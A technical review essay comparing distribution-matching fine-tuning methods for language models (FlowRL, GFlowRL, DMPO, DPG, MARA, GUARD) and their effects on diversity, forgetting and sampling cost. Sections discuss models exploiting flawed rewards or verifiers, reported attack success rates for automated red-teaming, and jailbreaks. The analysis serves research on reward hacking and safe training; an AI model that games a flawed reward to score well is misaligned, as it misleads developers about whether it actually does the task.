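This is decent evidence that FlowRL's attempts differ more from each other. But a score of 2 on the judge's scale means that 11 to 13 of the 16 attempts use the same main approach, so FlowRL's typical variety is still modest. The judge also rated wrong attempts, which make up at least three quarters of FlowRL's answers to AIME problems, so a model can score well by failing in many different ways. The comparison doesn't include the untrained model, so we can't tell whether FlowRL preserved the original variety or just lost less of it.

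The paper also says that rewards vary more under FlowRL and takes this as a sign of exploration. In the five comparisons it reports after the start of training, FlowRL has the higher standard deviation of reward in three and GRPO in two. With a yes/no reward, the standard deviation depends only on the pass rate, so it does not measure how many different solutions the policy finds.

### Training on stale samples

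*Trajectory Balance with Asynchrony* (Bartoldson, Venkatraman and colleagues, 2025) trains on answers generated by earlier versions of the policy. It omits the importance weights that FlowRL uses, because trajectory balance doesn't need them if the policy can represent the target.

Their method, TBA, is designed to keep hardware busy by running generation and training continuously, at the same time. Generation is the slower step because a model produces an answer one token at a time but can compute the probability of a finished answer in a single parallel pass. If the two steps took turns, the training hardware would be idle much of the time. On a system with 16 processors, 15 generate answers with a slightly outdated copy of the policy and the other one trains the policy.

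The generating machines store their answers and rewards, and periodically add them to a shared replay buffer. The trainer then draws several answers per question and uses the average of their log Z estimates, as described earlier. For some questions it prioritizes recent answers, and for others it chooses by reward. Bartoldson and colleagues warn that training only on high-reward answers can cause collapse, so when choosing by reward they sometimes sample high-reward and low-reward answers equally often. They also generate more answers than they need for each update, because independent samples are often duplicates.

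The team tested TBA on grade-school mathematics, summaries of Reddit posts and automated red-teaming, where a model learns to write prompts that make another model produce harmful text. They report that TBA trains at least four times as fast as existing methods and performs as well or better. For mathematics, they used a model with about a billion parameters that started at 40.3% accuracy.

These tasks involve much shorter texts than the reasoning models' 8,000 tokens. TBA also uses the log-probability of the whole text without dividing by length, so its target is the true reward-tilted distribution. The results support using stale samples to save time, but TBA was not tested on chains of thought so long that the summed log-probabilities become unstable.

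### GFlowRL and larger models

Liu and colleagues at Microsoft, two of whom also worked on FlowRL, designed GFlowRL to fix FlowRL's instability. They found that FlowRL failed to converge on red-teaming, where rewards are rarer and noisier, and on mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only some of their parameters. In these models, the routing can differ between generation and training, so even fresh samples are slightly off policy.

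Liu and colleagues replace the learned Z with the batch average, clip large residuals and keep the length normalization and importance weights. GFlowRL then trained stably on all of these tasks. Average accuracy on the six mathematics benchmarks was:

| Model | Untrained | GRPO | FlowRL | GFlowRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 23.0 | 32.5 | 35.6 | 40.9 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 22.7 | 38.3 | 48.4 | 50.4 |
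| Qwen3-30B-A3B (mixture of experts) | 74.5 | 75.8 | did not converge | 78.3 |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B (mixture of experts) | 81.3 | 82.4 | did not converge | 83.4 |

On the largest model, GFlowRL beats GRPO by only about one point, though GFlowRL trained for 30 steps and GRPO for 100. In coding, a 14-billion-parameter model trained with GFlowRL reached a Codeforces rating of 2,048, 112 points above DeepCoder, which was trained with GRPO from the same base model. In red-teaming, GFlowRL succeeded on the first attempt 82.5% of the time on AdvBench and 79.5% on HarmBench, compared with 80.1% and 75.0% for the best earlier method.

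The comparison with FlowRL on the Qwen2.5 models isn't well controlled. The scores for PPO, GRPO and FlowRL appear to be copied from Zhu and colleagues, because they match the published scores almost to the last digit. But GFlowRL's listed settings include 16 answers per question in training instead of 8, and a different sampling temperature in evaluation. If the scores were copied, the table also doesn't replicate FlowRL's results.

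GFlowRL's ablations suggest that clipping matters more than the partition function, Z. Removing clipping lowers the 7-billion-parameter model's average from 40.9% to 37.0%, a loss of 3.9 points out of the 5.3-point gain over FlowRL. That leaves 1.4 points for the new estimate of Z and the other changes in settings combined.

Clipping also moves the method further from distribution matching. With GFlowRL's 1/β of 8 and half the answers right, the residuals start at −4 for right answers and +4 for wrong ones. If the bounds are the paper's listed clip ratios, 0.2 and 0.28, these residuals all fall outside them, and only their sign affects the update. Liu and colleagues say the unequal bounds let training raise underrepresented answers more aggressively than it lowers others, but the printed formula has the opposite effect, because right answers have negative residuals, which get the tighter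 bound.

The clip doesn't change the optimum, because all residuals are zero at the target and the clip is inactive near it. But a few hundred training steps may not get close to the optimum. Average accuracy stayed between 36.4% and 38.2% as 1/β varied from 1 to 15, which makes sense if length normalization turns even a value of 1 into a tilt of a thousand or more.

GFlowRL also received the highest diversity score, 3.93, compared with 2.64 for FlowRL and 1.21 for GRPO. Its loss does little to balance right answers, so this diversity may come from the clipping or from limited training rather than from matching the target. Removing the base-model term while keeping everything else the same would test this.

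### Diffusion language models

GRPO and trajectory balance both need the policy's log-probability for a text, which is hard to compute for diffusion language models. Models such as LLaDA and Dream begin with a fully masked answer and fill in the tokens in any order. The probability of a text is its average probability over all possible orders, and a 256-token text has about 10⁵⁰⁷ of them.

Zhu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing Reasoning for Diffusion LLMs via Distribution Matching Policy Optimization*, a different team from FlowRL's, avoid this sum by minimizing forward KL. Their method, DMPO, treats an answer y and the order σ in which the model wrote it as a pair. For one given order, the probability is an ordinary product over tokens. The logarithm of the importance weight, up to a constant, is

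r(y)/β + log(π₀(y; σ)/q(y; σ))

where q is a recent copy of the policy. DMPO applies a softmax to these values over all sampled answers to the same question, which is equivalent to estimating Z(x) from the group. It then masks random parts of each finished answer and trains the model to restore them, with each answer counting in proportion to its weight. The unweighted version of this loss is the standard way to train a masked diffusion model, and it is an upper bound on −log π_θ(y).

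Zhu, Guo and colleagues found that this fails with small groups. Suppose β = 0.2 and the base model produces A, A, B and C, where A is wrong and B and C are right. The softmax gives B and C weights of 0.497 each and each A a weight of 0.003, which works well. But if the model produces A four times, each A gets a weight of 0.25 and training makes the wrong answer more likely. DMPO subtracts a baseline from the weights, as DPG does. With a baseline of 0.25, the four As would have no effect, and the wrong answers in the mixed group would get negative weights.

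DMPO shows that developers can train reasoning models with forward KL using only samples from the policy. Its largest reported gains on any benchmark are 68 percentage points over the base model and 40 over earlier reinforcement learning methods. A 68-point gain is possible only if the base model started at 32% or less.

DMPO's gains may come partly from more accurate probabilities, so the choice of target may not be the main reason for them. An earlier method, diffu-GRPO, estimates the probability of an answer by treating its tokens as independent given the prompt. DMPO's weights use the answer's actual probability for the order in which the model wrote it. A version of DMPO that kept these probabilities but maximized reward instead of matching the target would separate the two effects.

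## Resistance to degeneration and loss of diversity

Fine-tuning can damage a language model in at least four ways. The model may write repetitive or incoherent text. It may write good text but give almost the same answer every time. It may lose abilities that the training didn't exercise, or it may score well by exploiting a flaw in the reward. An explicit target protects against each of these failures differently.

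| Failure | What an explicit target can do | What it cannot do |
|---|---|---|
| Repetitive or incoherent text | Keep such text as rare, relative to other acceptable text, as in the base model | Prevent it if the reward strongly favors it |
| Collapse onto a few answers | State how common each good answer should be | Make the policy reach those proportions |
| Forgetting of other abilities | Keep the policy close to the base model on the training prompts | Constrain the policy on any other prompt |
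| Exploitation of a flawed reward | Limit how much more common an exploit becomes | Tell an exploit from an honest success |

### Seventeen constraints on GPT-2

In 2020, Khalifa and colleagues compared KL-adaptive DPG with three reward-based methods on 17 tasks. Each task required every GPT-2 text to pass one yes/no check. Nine tasks required a particular word. The most common was "US", which occurs in 7 of every 1,000 GPT-2 texts, and the rarest was "amusing", which occurs in 6 of every 100,000. Four tasks required at least one word from a list on a topic such as politics or kitchens. The other four each required a classifier to give the text a particular label: positive, very positive, very negative or clickbait.

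The first baseline was REINFORCE with the check as its reward. The second was REINFORCE with the score P as its reward, so it used the same formula as DPG but maximized the score. The third was PPO with a penalty for KL divergence from GPT-2.

REINFORCE soon reached the highest compliance, but it moved very far from GPT-2 and its texts became repetitive. DPG's compliance rose smoothly and was still below 100% when training stopped after 30,000 steps. PPO's compliance was slightly higher than DPG's, but its texts were less varied and its training was much less stable. Averaged over the tasks, DPG stayed closest to GPT-2 and had the best diversity scores overall.

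The team also tracked each policy's forward KL from the filtered target. DPG's fell steadily and ended lower than any competitor's. Since DPG minimizes this divergence directly, the diversity scores are more independent evidence than this result.

Its small divergence from GPT-2 should also be interpreted with care, because a policy that complies less often can stay closer to GPT-2. GPT-2 writes "amazing" in about one text in a thousand. A policy that always includes the word must be at least 6.9 nats from GPT-2, while one that includes it 60% of the time can be as close as 3.5. PPO complied only slightly more often, so this matters less for the comparison with PPO than for the one with REINFORCE.

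The samples for the "very positive" task show that incoherence and collapse can occur separately. The published REINFORCE samples were all different, but they contained strings such as "performance performance performance". REINFORCE on P produced the same fluent sentence, "Thank you for supporting the journalism that our community needs!", in all 10,000 outputs, so the collapse would not be visible in a single output. PPO produced that sentence 4,418 times and another newspaper slogan 3,560 times, which together made up 80% of its outputs. The published DPG samples each occurred once.

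REINFORCE with P as the reward collapsed in the way Parshakova and colleagues had warned about. Many texts tie for the highest ordinary reward, but usually only one has the highest P.

PPO's collapse is more surprising, because its KL penalty gives it a reward-tilted target in which very positive texts keep the same relative proportions as in GPT-2. For one sentence to make up 44% of that target, it would have to make up at least 44% of GPT-2's very positive texts, which it almost certainly does not. The PPO policy must therefore have been far from the optimum of its own objective. DPG also had a diverse target and came closer to it.

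### Theorem proving in Lean

Kruszewski and colleagues ran the most direct test on a larger model in December 2025. They started from DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5-SFT, a 7-billion-parameter model that writes formal proofs in Lean. They used 10,000 solvable problems and held out 200 of them for testing. The target distribution was the base model filtered to keep only proofs that Lean verified.

Training lasted 200 steps, each using 512 proofs of up to 1,024 tokens. The α-DPG runs drew four proofs per problem and also used them to estimate Z. Estimating Z in advance from 128 base-model samples gave no clear improvement, so the four-sample estimate seems to have done little harm here.

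The baselines included GRPO without a KL penalty and two other policy-gradient methods, ReMax and GPG. Three variants of GRPO were meant to preserve diversity. One had a strong KL penalty (β = 0.1), one gave a bonus to correct proofs that had low probability under the policy, and one optimized pass@k directly. The table shows the percentage of test problems solved in one attempt and within 256. Premise entropy measures the variety of lemmas and earlier theorems that the proofs used.

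| Method | pass@1 | pass@256 | Premise entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 55.3 | 86.5 | 4.14 |
| GRPO | 70.0 | 81.0 | 2.60 |
| ReMax | 69.6 | 84.5 | 2.92 |
| GPG | 71.8 | 81.0 | 2.54 |
| GRPO, strong KL penalty | 60.7 | 87.0 | 3.94 |
| GRPO, bonus for unlikely proofs | 67.7 | 86.0 | 3.23 |
| GRPO, trained for pass@k | 55.9 | 87.5 | 4.27 |
| α-DPG, α = 0 (forward KL) | 61.8 | 88.0 | 3.90 |
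| α-DPG, α = 0.25 | 62.1 | 88.5 | 3.87 |
| α-DPG, α = 0.5 | 62.8 | 86.5 | 3.86 |
| α-DPG, α = 0.75 | 64.8 | 86.5 | 3.68 |
| α-DPG, α = 0.9 | 67.0 | 86.0 | 3.47 |
| α-DPG, α = 0.96 | 69.7 | 86.0 | 3.16 |
| α-DPG, α = 0.97 | 70.4 | 81.5 | 2.85 |
| α-DPG, α = 0.999 | 71.7 | 81.5 | 2.54 |

GRPO raised single-attempt accuracy by 15 points, but the base model solved more problems when both had 16 or 256 attempts per problem. Raising α in α-DPG moved the policy from wide coverage toward GRPO's results, and at α = 0.999 its scores at all three attempt counts nearly matched those of GPG. α-DPG therefore lets developers choose how much coverage to exchange for accuracy.

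The claim that a low α covers more than every alternative rests on a margin of only a few problems. Each test problem counts for half a point, so the model trained with α = 0.25 solved 177 problems, compared with 175 for GRPO trained for pass@k and 173 for the base model. Its lead over plain GRPO, which solved 162, is much more convincing.

The GRPO variants also did well. The one with a bonus for unlikely proofs had almost the same accuracy and coverage as α = 0.9. The comparison isn't fully controlled, because this variant and the one trained for pass@k drew 32 proofs for each of 16 problems per step, while the other methods drew four proofs for each of 128 problems.

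Kruszewski and colleagues also tracked individual problems. Under GRPO and α = 0.999, many problems of medium difficulty became easy, but others became unsolvable in 256 attempts. GRPO solved 11 fewer problems in total than the base model, so it must have lost at least 11. With α = 0.25, the policy lost only three, so it must have gained about seven. A split of seven to three could easily arise by chance.

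"Unsolvable" here means that a fixed number of samples contained no proof, so some of these losses may also be sampling noise. If the base model proves a theorem once in 256 attempts on average, it has a 37% chance of failing in a fresh set of 256 attempts, even without any training.

On one inspected problem, GRPO produced 16 identical proofs. The base model already gave high probability to the proofs from every trained model. This fits the view that training reweights solutions the base model already had, though a single problem can't establish that in general.

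No policy came close to the filtered target, which is correct on every attempt. The test problems were not in the training set, so the gap reflects both imperfect matching and imperfect generalization. Kruszewski and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only one task and one base model. To keep training stable at small α, they used clipping instead of Khalifa and colleagues' adaptive proposal, which requires a second copy of the model in memory.

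### Two explanations for collapse

Kruszewski and colleagues argue that the filtered target is sound and that diversity is lost because reinforcement learning uses reverse KL to approximate that target with a restricted policy. In *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) argue that the target itself is the problem, because commonly used rewards and values of β give it little diversity, so even a policy that matches it perfectly will have little diversity.

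The second explanation is strongest when rewards are unequal. If two answers are equally likely under the base model, the ratio of their probabilities under the tilted distribution is exp(difference in reward/β). With β = 0.001, which GX-Chen and colleagues describe as common, a reward difference of 0.1 makes the better answer about 10⁴³ times as likely. Changing the divergence can't help, because a policy that kept both answers common would not match the target.

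The optimum of KL-penalized training gives every answer a nonzero probability, but the model can still collapse, because an answer with a probability of, say, 10⁻⁴³ will never appear in a sample in practice. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) correctly proves that the probabilities are nonzero, but wrongly concludes from this that the model cannot collapse.

In the four-answer example, suppose a grader gives D a reward of 1, B and C a reward of 0.9, and A a reward of 0. The target then depends strongly on β:

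| Rewards | β | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B, C and D equal | 0.2 | 0.007 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| D slightly higher | 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.56 | 0.28 | 0.15 |
| D slightly higher | 0.02 | 0 | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.94 |
| D slightly higher | 0.001 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The zeros are rounded. At β = 0.001, even exact training by forward KL would produce a model that always answers D, although B and C are nearly as good.

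The argument is much weaker when the rewards are equal. The tilt then keeps B, C and D in the base model's proportions at every β, so the target is no narrower than the correct part of the base model. Part of the dispute is about what diversity means. Kruszewski and colleagues count keeping the original proportions as success. GX-Chen and colleagues count it as a failure if the base model strongly prefers one answer, for example by giving one proof 99% of the time and another 1%. They call a target multimodal only if all high-reward answers have high probability.

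Reverse KL is most plausibly to blame for a loss of diversity when the network can't represent its target. In that case, minimizing reverse KL with a small β favors the narrow policy from earlier, which almost always answers B. In Dymetman's three-token calculation, it favored a single text even though the filtered target was diverse.

The Lean results support this explanation less well than they seem to. Plain GRPO lost the most coverage, but it had no KL penalty, so it was maximizing reward and had no reverse-KL target. The variant with β = 0.1 had a reverse-KL target very close to the filter, since the tilt multiplies the odds of a correct proof by about 22,000. If reverse KL favored accuracy at the expense of coverage, this variant should have had high accuracy and low coverage. Instead, its accuracy was low (60.7%) and its coverage was high (87.0%), almost the same as forward KL's 61.8%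 and 88.0%.

That comparison also has a weakness, because the variant may not have minimized reverse KL exactly. GX-Chen and colleagues mention that some implementations of GRPO may have accidentally estimated a forward-KL penalty. The variant may also have been far from its optimum when it stopped after 200 steps.

### What the training runs add

GX-Chen and colleagues first tested their account on a toy policy with 100 possible outputs and a separate logit for each, so it could represent any target. With unequal rewards and a small β, the policy collapsed onto the highest-reward answer, as the formula predicts. When two correct answers had equal rewards but one was 15 times as likely under the base model, the trained policy kept that ratio. Reverse KL did not make the policy narrower than its target in this test.

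Their first language-model experiment is harder to explain by the target alone. They asked Qwen2.5-3B for a random integer, either 1 or 2, and gave a reward of 1 for either number in the right format. Across several values of β and random seeds, the model ended up giving only one of the two numbers in all but one run. Most runs settled on 1, which the base model preferred.

If the base model preferred 1 by a hundred to one, a policy that matched the target would look almost collapsed. If it preferred 1 by two to one, a third of the valid answers should still have been 2. Neither ratio explains the runs that settled on 2, because with equal rewards the target never makes the less likely answer the more common one. Those runs missed their target, so training must have contributed to the collapse.

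Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, offer a third explanation, which concerns the updates. When a policy has one logit per answer and maximizes expected reward, the log-ratio of two answers changes at the rate

π_θ(i)·(r(i) − J) − π_θ(j)·(r(j) − J)

Whenever two equally good answers both earn more than the average reward J, the more common one gains on the other. The same feedback favored B in the first REINFORCE example. It can occur without a restricted network or unequal rewards.

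Sinha and colleagues overstate how fast and how inevitable this is. They describe the lead as growing exponentially, but with equal rewards the advantage r − J shrinks as wrong answers disappear, so the growth slows. In the four-answer example, the ratio of B to C eventually grows only as the square root of training time. They also write that their equation holds regardless of KL regularization, but it holds only if the objective doesn't include the KL penalty.

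A penalty counteracts this narrowing. For the narrow policy at β = 0.2, the reward minus the penalty is 0.77 for B and 1.54 for C, so C now scores higher. At β = 0.001, the gap shrinks from 0.78 to 0.004. The target still contains C in its original proportion, but the incentive to produce C is 200 times weaker, and noise or the remaining wrong answers can easily outweigh it. This may explain why runs with a small β collapse in practice even when their target does not.

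### Changing the target to force diversity

GX-Chen and colleagues propose a remedy called Mode Anchored Reward Augmentation (MARA). It picks the correct answer z that the base model considers most likely and raises the reward of every other correct answer y to

r(z) + β·(log π₀(z) − log π₀(y))

In the four-answer example with β = 0.2, B is the anchor, and the bonus raises C's reward to 1.14 and D's to 1.36. This exactly cancels the differences in the base model's probabilities for the three answers, so the target gives B, C and D 33% each. In many MARA runs on the integer task, the model learned to produce 1 and 2 about equally often and kept the right format.

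Sinha and colleagues instead divide each reward by the frequency of its outcome in the sampled group. If the four samples are A, B, B and C, and B and C each have a reward of 1, B's reward becomes 1/0.5 = 2 and C's becomes 1/0.25 = 4. The paper presents this as a correction to expected reward, but in its basic form it is DPG. Dividing the reward by the policy's probability gives P/π_θ with P = r, the weight that lowers the forward KL to a target proportional to the reward. The method therefore changes both the target and the divergence, so we can't tell from its success which of the two caused the collapse.

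On a two-dimensional grid with several equally good regions, GRPO and FlowRL concentrated on one region, while this method covered them all. Its distance from the target was about a tenth of theirs. On a four-dimensional grid the advantage was much smaller, with a distance of 0.00037 compared with 0.00052. FlowRL's failure suggests that a method can aim to match a distribution and still collapse, though FlowRL's normalized rewards give it a different target from the one in this test.

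Giving every correct answer equal probability makes sense when the answers are integers, but with long texts it can bring back degeneration. A proof remains correct when padded with irrelevant comments, and there are far more padded proofs than clean ones. A uniform distribution over correct texts would put most of its probability on padded ones, because it ignores the base model's preferences among them. MARA's language-model experiments stopped well before this uniform limit. Sinha and colleagues avoid the problem by counting outcomes instead of texts, which requires deciding which texts represent the same outcome.

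### An experiment to separate the causes

Each side has varied the factor it considers important while keeping the other fixed. Diversity changed both when Kruszewski and colleagues varied the divergence and when GX-Chen and colleagues varied the target. Both factors can therefore matter, but neither result shows which one causes diversity to collapse in ordinary training.

The integer task would allow a cleaner test, because its target is easy to calculate. One would first measure how often the base model answers 1 and 2 in the right format, then train toward the original target and MARA's uniform target, using forward and reverse KL for each, with many seeds. If the target causes the loss of diversity, the final ratio of 1s to 2s should follow the target's ratio under both divergences. If reverse KL causes it, only the reverse-KL runs should become narrower than their target.

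A second set of runs could start from a policy already trained on exact samples from the target. If reverse-KL training leaves that policy unchanged, the path from the base model is the likely cause of collapse. If the policy moves away from the target and settles on one answer, the network or the sampling noise is a more likely cause. Repeating the runs with larger batches would help distinguish the effect of the network from that of the noise. The gradual increase in α that Kruszewski and colleagues propose addresses the same question for proofs, where nobody can calculate the target exactly.

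The existing evidence suggests that the target distribution explains loss of diversity better than training does when rewards are graded and β is very small. With a yes/no verifier, the target can explain only the imbalance already in the base model, so any further narrowing comes from training.

### Forgetting other abilities

A target for theorem proving specifies only how to answer theorem-proving prompts, but the same parameters also determine how the model translates and converses. A policy could match the target perfectly on every training prompt and become useless on other tasks. A KL penalty computed only on the training prompts has the same limitation.

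In principle, a developer can easily remedy this within the framework by adding prompts from other tasks and using a verifier that accepts every answer. The target for those prompts is then the base model, so the pseudo-reward starts at zero and corrects the policy only when it drifts. This requires extra samples and protects only the kinds of prompts that the developer thought to include.

There is much less evidence on forgetting than on diversity. Kruszewski and colleagues tested their provers only on Lean problems, and the evaluation of conditional DPG also covered only the trained tasks. GRPO's loss of the ability to solve some problems is a form of forgetting, but within the same skill. A model that preserves proof variety may still have lost unrelated abilities.

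### Exploiting a flawed reward

The filtered target includes any exploit that the verifier accepts, but it limits how common the exploit becomes. Suppose the base model solves a problem honestly 1% of the time and finds an exploit once in a million attempts. Filtering keeps that ratio, so exploits make up only 0.01% of the target. A reward maximizer has no such limit, since an exploit receives the same reward as an honest solution.

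This protection disappears on the hardest problems. If the honest success rate is one in ten million, the same exploit makes up 91% of the target. The protection also disappears if the exploit earns a higher graded reward than honest solutions. At β = 0.1, a one-point advantage multiplies the exploit's frequency relative to honest solutions by about 22,000. With an honest success rate of 1%, this raises the exploit's share of the target from 0.01% to 69%.

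Methods that equalize the probabilities of correct answers weaken the protection further. If D in the four-answer example is an exploit, the ordinary filtered target gives it 10% of the probability and MARA's target gives it 33%. MARA adds the largest bonus to the accepted answers with the lowest probability under the base model, and these often include strange answers that fool a grader.

One experiment by GX-Chen and colleagues is relevant here, though they designed it to measure quality and diversity. They trained Qwen3-1.7B on user requests with one reward model, then scored its answers with another. A model that had only learned the first reward model's quirks should have improved little on the second. The natural comparison is with RLOO, the REINFORCE-style method to which they added MARA.

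| Method | Training reward | Second reward model | Distinct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 10.94 | 1.17 | 4.01 |
| GRPO | 14.80 | 1.32 | 3.96 |
| RLOO | 15.56 | 1.28 | 3.88 |
| MARA with reverse-KL penalty | 15.42 | 1.45 | 4.14 |
| MARA with forward-KL penalty | 15.33 | 1.60 | 4.62 |

RLOO had the highest training reward, but its score from the second reward model rose by only 0.11, about the size of the standard error. MARA with a forward-KL penalty gained 0.44 on that score. One would expect the opposite if MARA had amplified exploits. However, the two reward models may share weaknesses, and neither score is a human judgment. All four methods also produced answers with less semantic variety than the base model's.

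The Lean experiments provide little evidence about exploitation, because a proof assistant is far harder to fool than a learned grader. Measuring exploitation directly would require a training reward with a known flaw and a reliable second check that training never uses. One could then compare methods at the same training reward by counting how many rewarded outputs fail the second check.

Diversity can also conflict with strict compliance. Kruszewski and colleagues warn that their low-α policies follow the verifier less strictly. This carries little risk for proofs, since Lean rejects invalid ones, but it would matter more if the verifier represented a safety rule and nobody checked the outputs after training.

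## Training a sampler or sampling at run time

A developer can also sample from a target without training, for example by rejection sampling from the base model. Dai and Du describe fine-tuning as a way to amortize run-time search, since training does the search once and the policy then needs less of it for each prompt. Whether fine-tuning is worthwhile depends on how many outputs the developer needs and how closely they must follow the target.

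### The break-even point

If the base model passes with probability Z, rejection sampling takes 1/Z draws per output on average. A trained policy with acceptance rate A takes only 1/A, but its training has already used T samples. Training therefore pays for itself after

T / (1/Z − 1/A)

outputs. With Z = 0.001, A = 0.5 and T = 10 million, this is 10,000,000/998, or about 10,000 outputs. When Z is small, the result is close to T·Z, the number of acceptable texts the base model would have produced with the training budget. The policy's acceptance rate hardly matters here. Raising A from 0.5 to 1 lowers the break-even point by only ten outputs.

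In *Guaranteed Generation from Large Language Models*, Kim, Thonet and colleagues (2024) trained Gemma-2B, a 2-billion-parameter model, to write 30-token texts containing "amazing". Using up to 800,000 training samples, they raised the acceptance rate from 0.23% to 41.6%. By the formula, training at these rates reduces the total number of samples, including those used for training, for more than about 1,850 outputs.

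A training sample takes more compute than a plain draw, which the formula ignores. The program must also run each training sample through the frozen base model to score it and through the policy again to compute the gradient, and the gradient step takes about three times the arithmetic of a single pass. If a training sample takes five times as much compute as a plain draw, the first example breaks even at about 50,000 outputs.

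Prompts also differ in difficulty. Rejection sampling needs 1/Z(x) draws per output on average for a prompt x, so the hardest prompts dominate the average over all prompts. If the base model passes half the time on half of the prompts and once in a thousand attempts on the rest, rejection sampling needs 501 draws per output on average, although about a quarter of single attempts pass. Training can save many of these draws, but only if the policy improves on hard prompts that it has not seen before.

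When the verifier changes, so does the target distribution. Run-time sampling can use the new verifier immediately, while a trained policy needs another round of training, perhaps starting from the old policy. If a developer revises the verifier every 5,000 outputs and retrains from scratch each time, the 10 million samples used for training in the first example would exceed the samples saved before the next revision.

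Waiting time can matter more than total computation. With enough hardware, a service can draw a thousand candidates in parallel, so the user waits little longer than for a single candidate, but the hardware still does a thousand times the computation. The number of draws needed also varies between outputs. If the average is 1,000, about one output in 20 takes more than 3,000.

### Why a trained policy keeps some error

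Rejection sampling from the base model gives exact samples, and other run-time methods can approach their target with more computation. A trained policy keeps whatever error remains when training stops. For example, Khalifa and colleagues' GPT-2 policies still violated constraints after training.

More training cannot always remove the error. Kim and colleagues prove that for some base models and verifiers, no autoregressive model that computes each token in polynomial time can match the filtered target. Polynomial time means that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the text's length.

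Their proof uses a base model that writes logic puzzles, each followed by a proposed solution. A puzzle consists of conditions on true/false variables, and the verifier quickly checks whether the proposed values satisfy every condition. The filtered target contains only puzzles with valid solutions, so it contains no unsolvable puzzles.

Suppose an autoregressive model matched this target. To check whether a puzzle has a solution, we could give the model the puzzle's text and multiply the probabilities of its tokens. The product would be positive if the puzzle has a solution and zero if it does not. This would be a polynomial-time test for the 3SAT problem, which exists only if P = NP, and most computer scientists believe that P = NP is false.

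The theorem rules out only exact matches, and only for some targets, so a policy could still come very close. An ordinary softmax model can't match a filter exactly because it never gives a text zero probability, but the proof shows that allowing exact zeros would not solve the problem in general.

Blocking forbidden tokens during generation does not generally sample from the target distribution either. Suppose the target is the original model's distribution restricted to texts without the word "malaria". Setting that word's probability to zero at every step keeps it out of the text. But the target also makes openings about mosquito-borne diseases less likely, because they often lead to the word. Blocking leaves those openings as common as before and changes only how they continue.

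Kim and colleagues tested a similar shortcut for including a word. If "amazing" had not appeared in the first 29 tokens, their program inserted it as the thirtieth. Every text therefore contained the word, but the forward KL from the target was 6.06 nats. This is almost the same as for the base model, which uses the word in one of 435 texts and has a forward KL of −log 0.0023 = 6.07 nats.

### Training a policy and rejecting its failures

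Kim and colleagues' method, GUARD, combines the two approaches. They train a policy to approximate the filtered target, then sample from the policy until the verifier accepts a text. Every output therefore passes the verifier, and the developer no longer needs hundreds of draws to get one.

Rejection changes the policy π into π′(y) = π(y)·v(y)/A, where A is the policy's acceptance rate. Every text in the target p passes the verifier, so for these texts π′ = π/A, and

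log(p(y)/π(y)) = log(p(y)/π′(y)) − log A

Averaging over p gives

KL(p‖π) = KL(p‖π′) − log A

The forward KL before rejection is thus the sum of the error that remains after rejection and the negative log of the acceptance rate. Neither term can be negative, so lowering the forward KL limits both. For example, a policy with a forward KL of 1 nat must have an acceptance rate of at least exp(−1) ≈ 37%, so it needs at most 2.7 draws per output on average.

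This also gives a new reason to prefer the broad policy in the four-answer example, which keeps the right answers in proportion but is wrong a quarter of the time:

| Policy | Acceptance rate | Draws per output | Forward KL before rejection | Forward KL after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.50 | 2 | 0.69 | 0 |
| Broad | 0.75 | 1.33 | 0.29 | 0 |
| Narrow | 0.99 | 1.01 | 0.96 | 0.95 |

A verifier can filter A out of the outputs, but it can't make a policy that almost always answers B produce C and D more often. If a verifier will be available at run time, coverage therefore matters more in training than the single-attempt success rate.

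GUARD therefore trains its policy with DPG, to which Kim and colleagues added a warm start. They put an instruction such as "Next sentence should contain 'amazing'" before the text, drew 10,000 samples from the prompted base model, and fine-tuned the model without the instruction on the samples that satisfied the constraint. They then trained this model further with DPG.

A second task was to continue a story with a negative opening so that its last sentence was highly positive. The acceptance rate of a GPT-2 fine-tuned on short stories rose from 0.5% to 30.6% on this task. The table compares the diversity of the texts left after rejection, measured by their overlap in two-word sequences (Self-BLEU) and their similarity in meaning. Lower values mean more diversity.

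| Source of the accepted texts | "Amazing": Self-BLEU | "Amazing": similarity | Stories: Self-BLEU | Stories: similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model (exact target) | 0.315 | 0.365 | 0.744 | 0.876 |
| Policy trained with DPG | 0.342 | 0.372 | 0.753 | 0.868 |
| Prompted base model | 0.438 | 0.488 | 0.827 | 0.956 |

Prompting requires no training and raises the acceptance rate, but it changes what the texts are about and how they develop. Prompted texts tended to use "amazing" near the beginning, while in the exact target distribution the word appears fairly evenly throughout the text. The warm start could still use the prompted model's many successful samples because DPG then moved the policy back toward the intended distribution.

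For "amazing", the forward KL after rejection was still 0.63 nats. Kim and colleagues call the distortion minimal, but that understates it, because a typical text from the target is only about half as likely to be sampled as it should be. The similar diversity scores suggest that the difference isn't simply a loss of variety. Both tasks use small models and short texts, and the story task has only five openings.

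More computation at run time can reduce this remaining error. Quasi-rejection sampling accepts a text with probability min(1, p(y)/(c·π(y))), so it also rejects some acceptable texts that the policy produces too often. A larger c brings the result closer to the target but requires more draws. Starting from a deliberately poor policy, Kim and colleagues halved a rough estimate of the divergence with 1.36 times the computation of plain rejection. Cutting the estimate to a tenth took almost 10 times the computation. Independent Metropolis–Hastings, a Markov chain method, needed 10 and 50 times the computation for the same two reductions.

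With the narrow policy, exact correction requires c = 30, because C is 30 times too rare. Each output then takes 30 draws on average. The untrained base model needs only two draws, so a policy with 99% accuracy can be a much worse starting point for exact sampling than one with 50% accuracy.

### When failures are dangerous

A policy that follows a rule 99.9% of the time produces about a thousand violations in a million outputs. This may be acceptable for a style rule but not for a ban on dangerous instructions, so a strict rule needs a check on the final output.

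Rejection guarantees only that the verifier accepted the output. Suppose 20% of the base model's outputs break a safety rule and the verifier misses a tenth of these. Accepted violations make up 2% of all outputs, and 0.02/0.82 = 2.4% of the accepted ones. A policy that matches the filtered target exactly has the same 2.4%, so neither more training toward this target nor more rejection will lower it. Kim and colleagues acknowledge this limitation. They suggest that GUARD could help against jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards), but their experiments don't test this.

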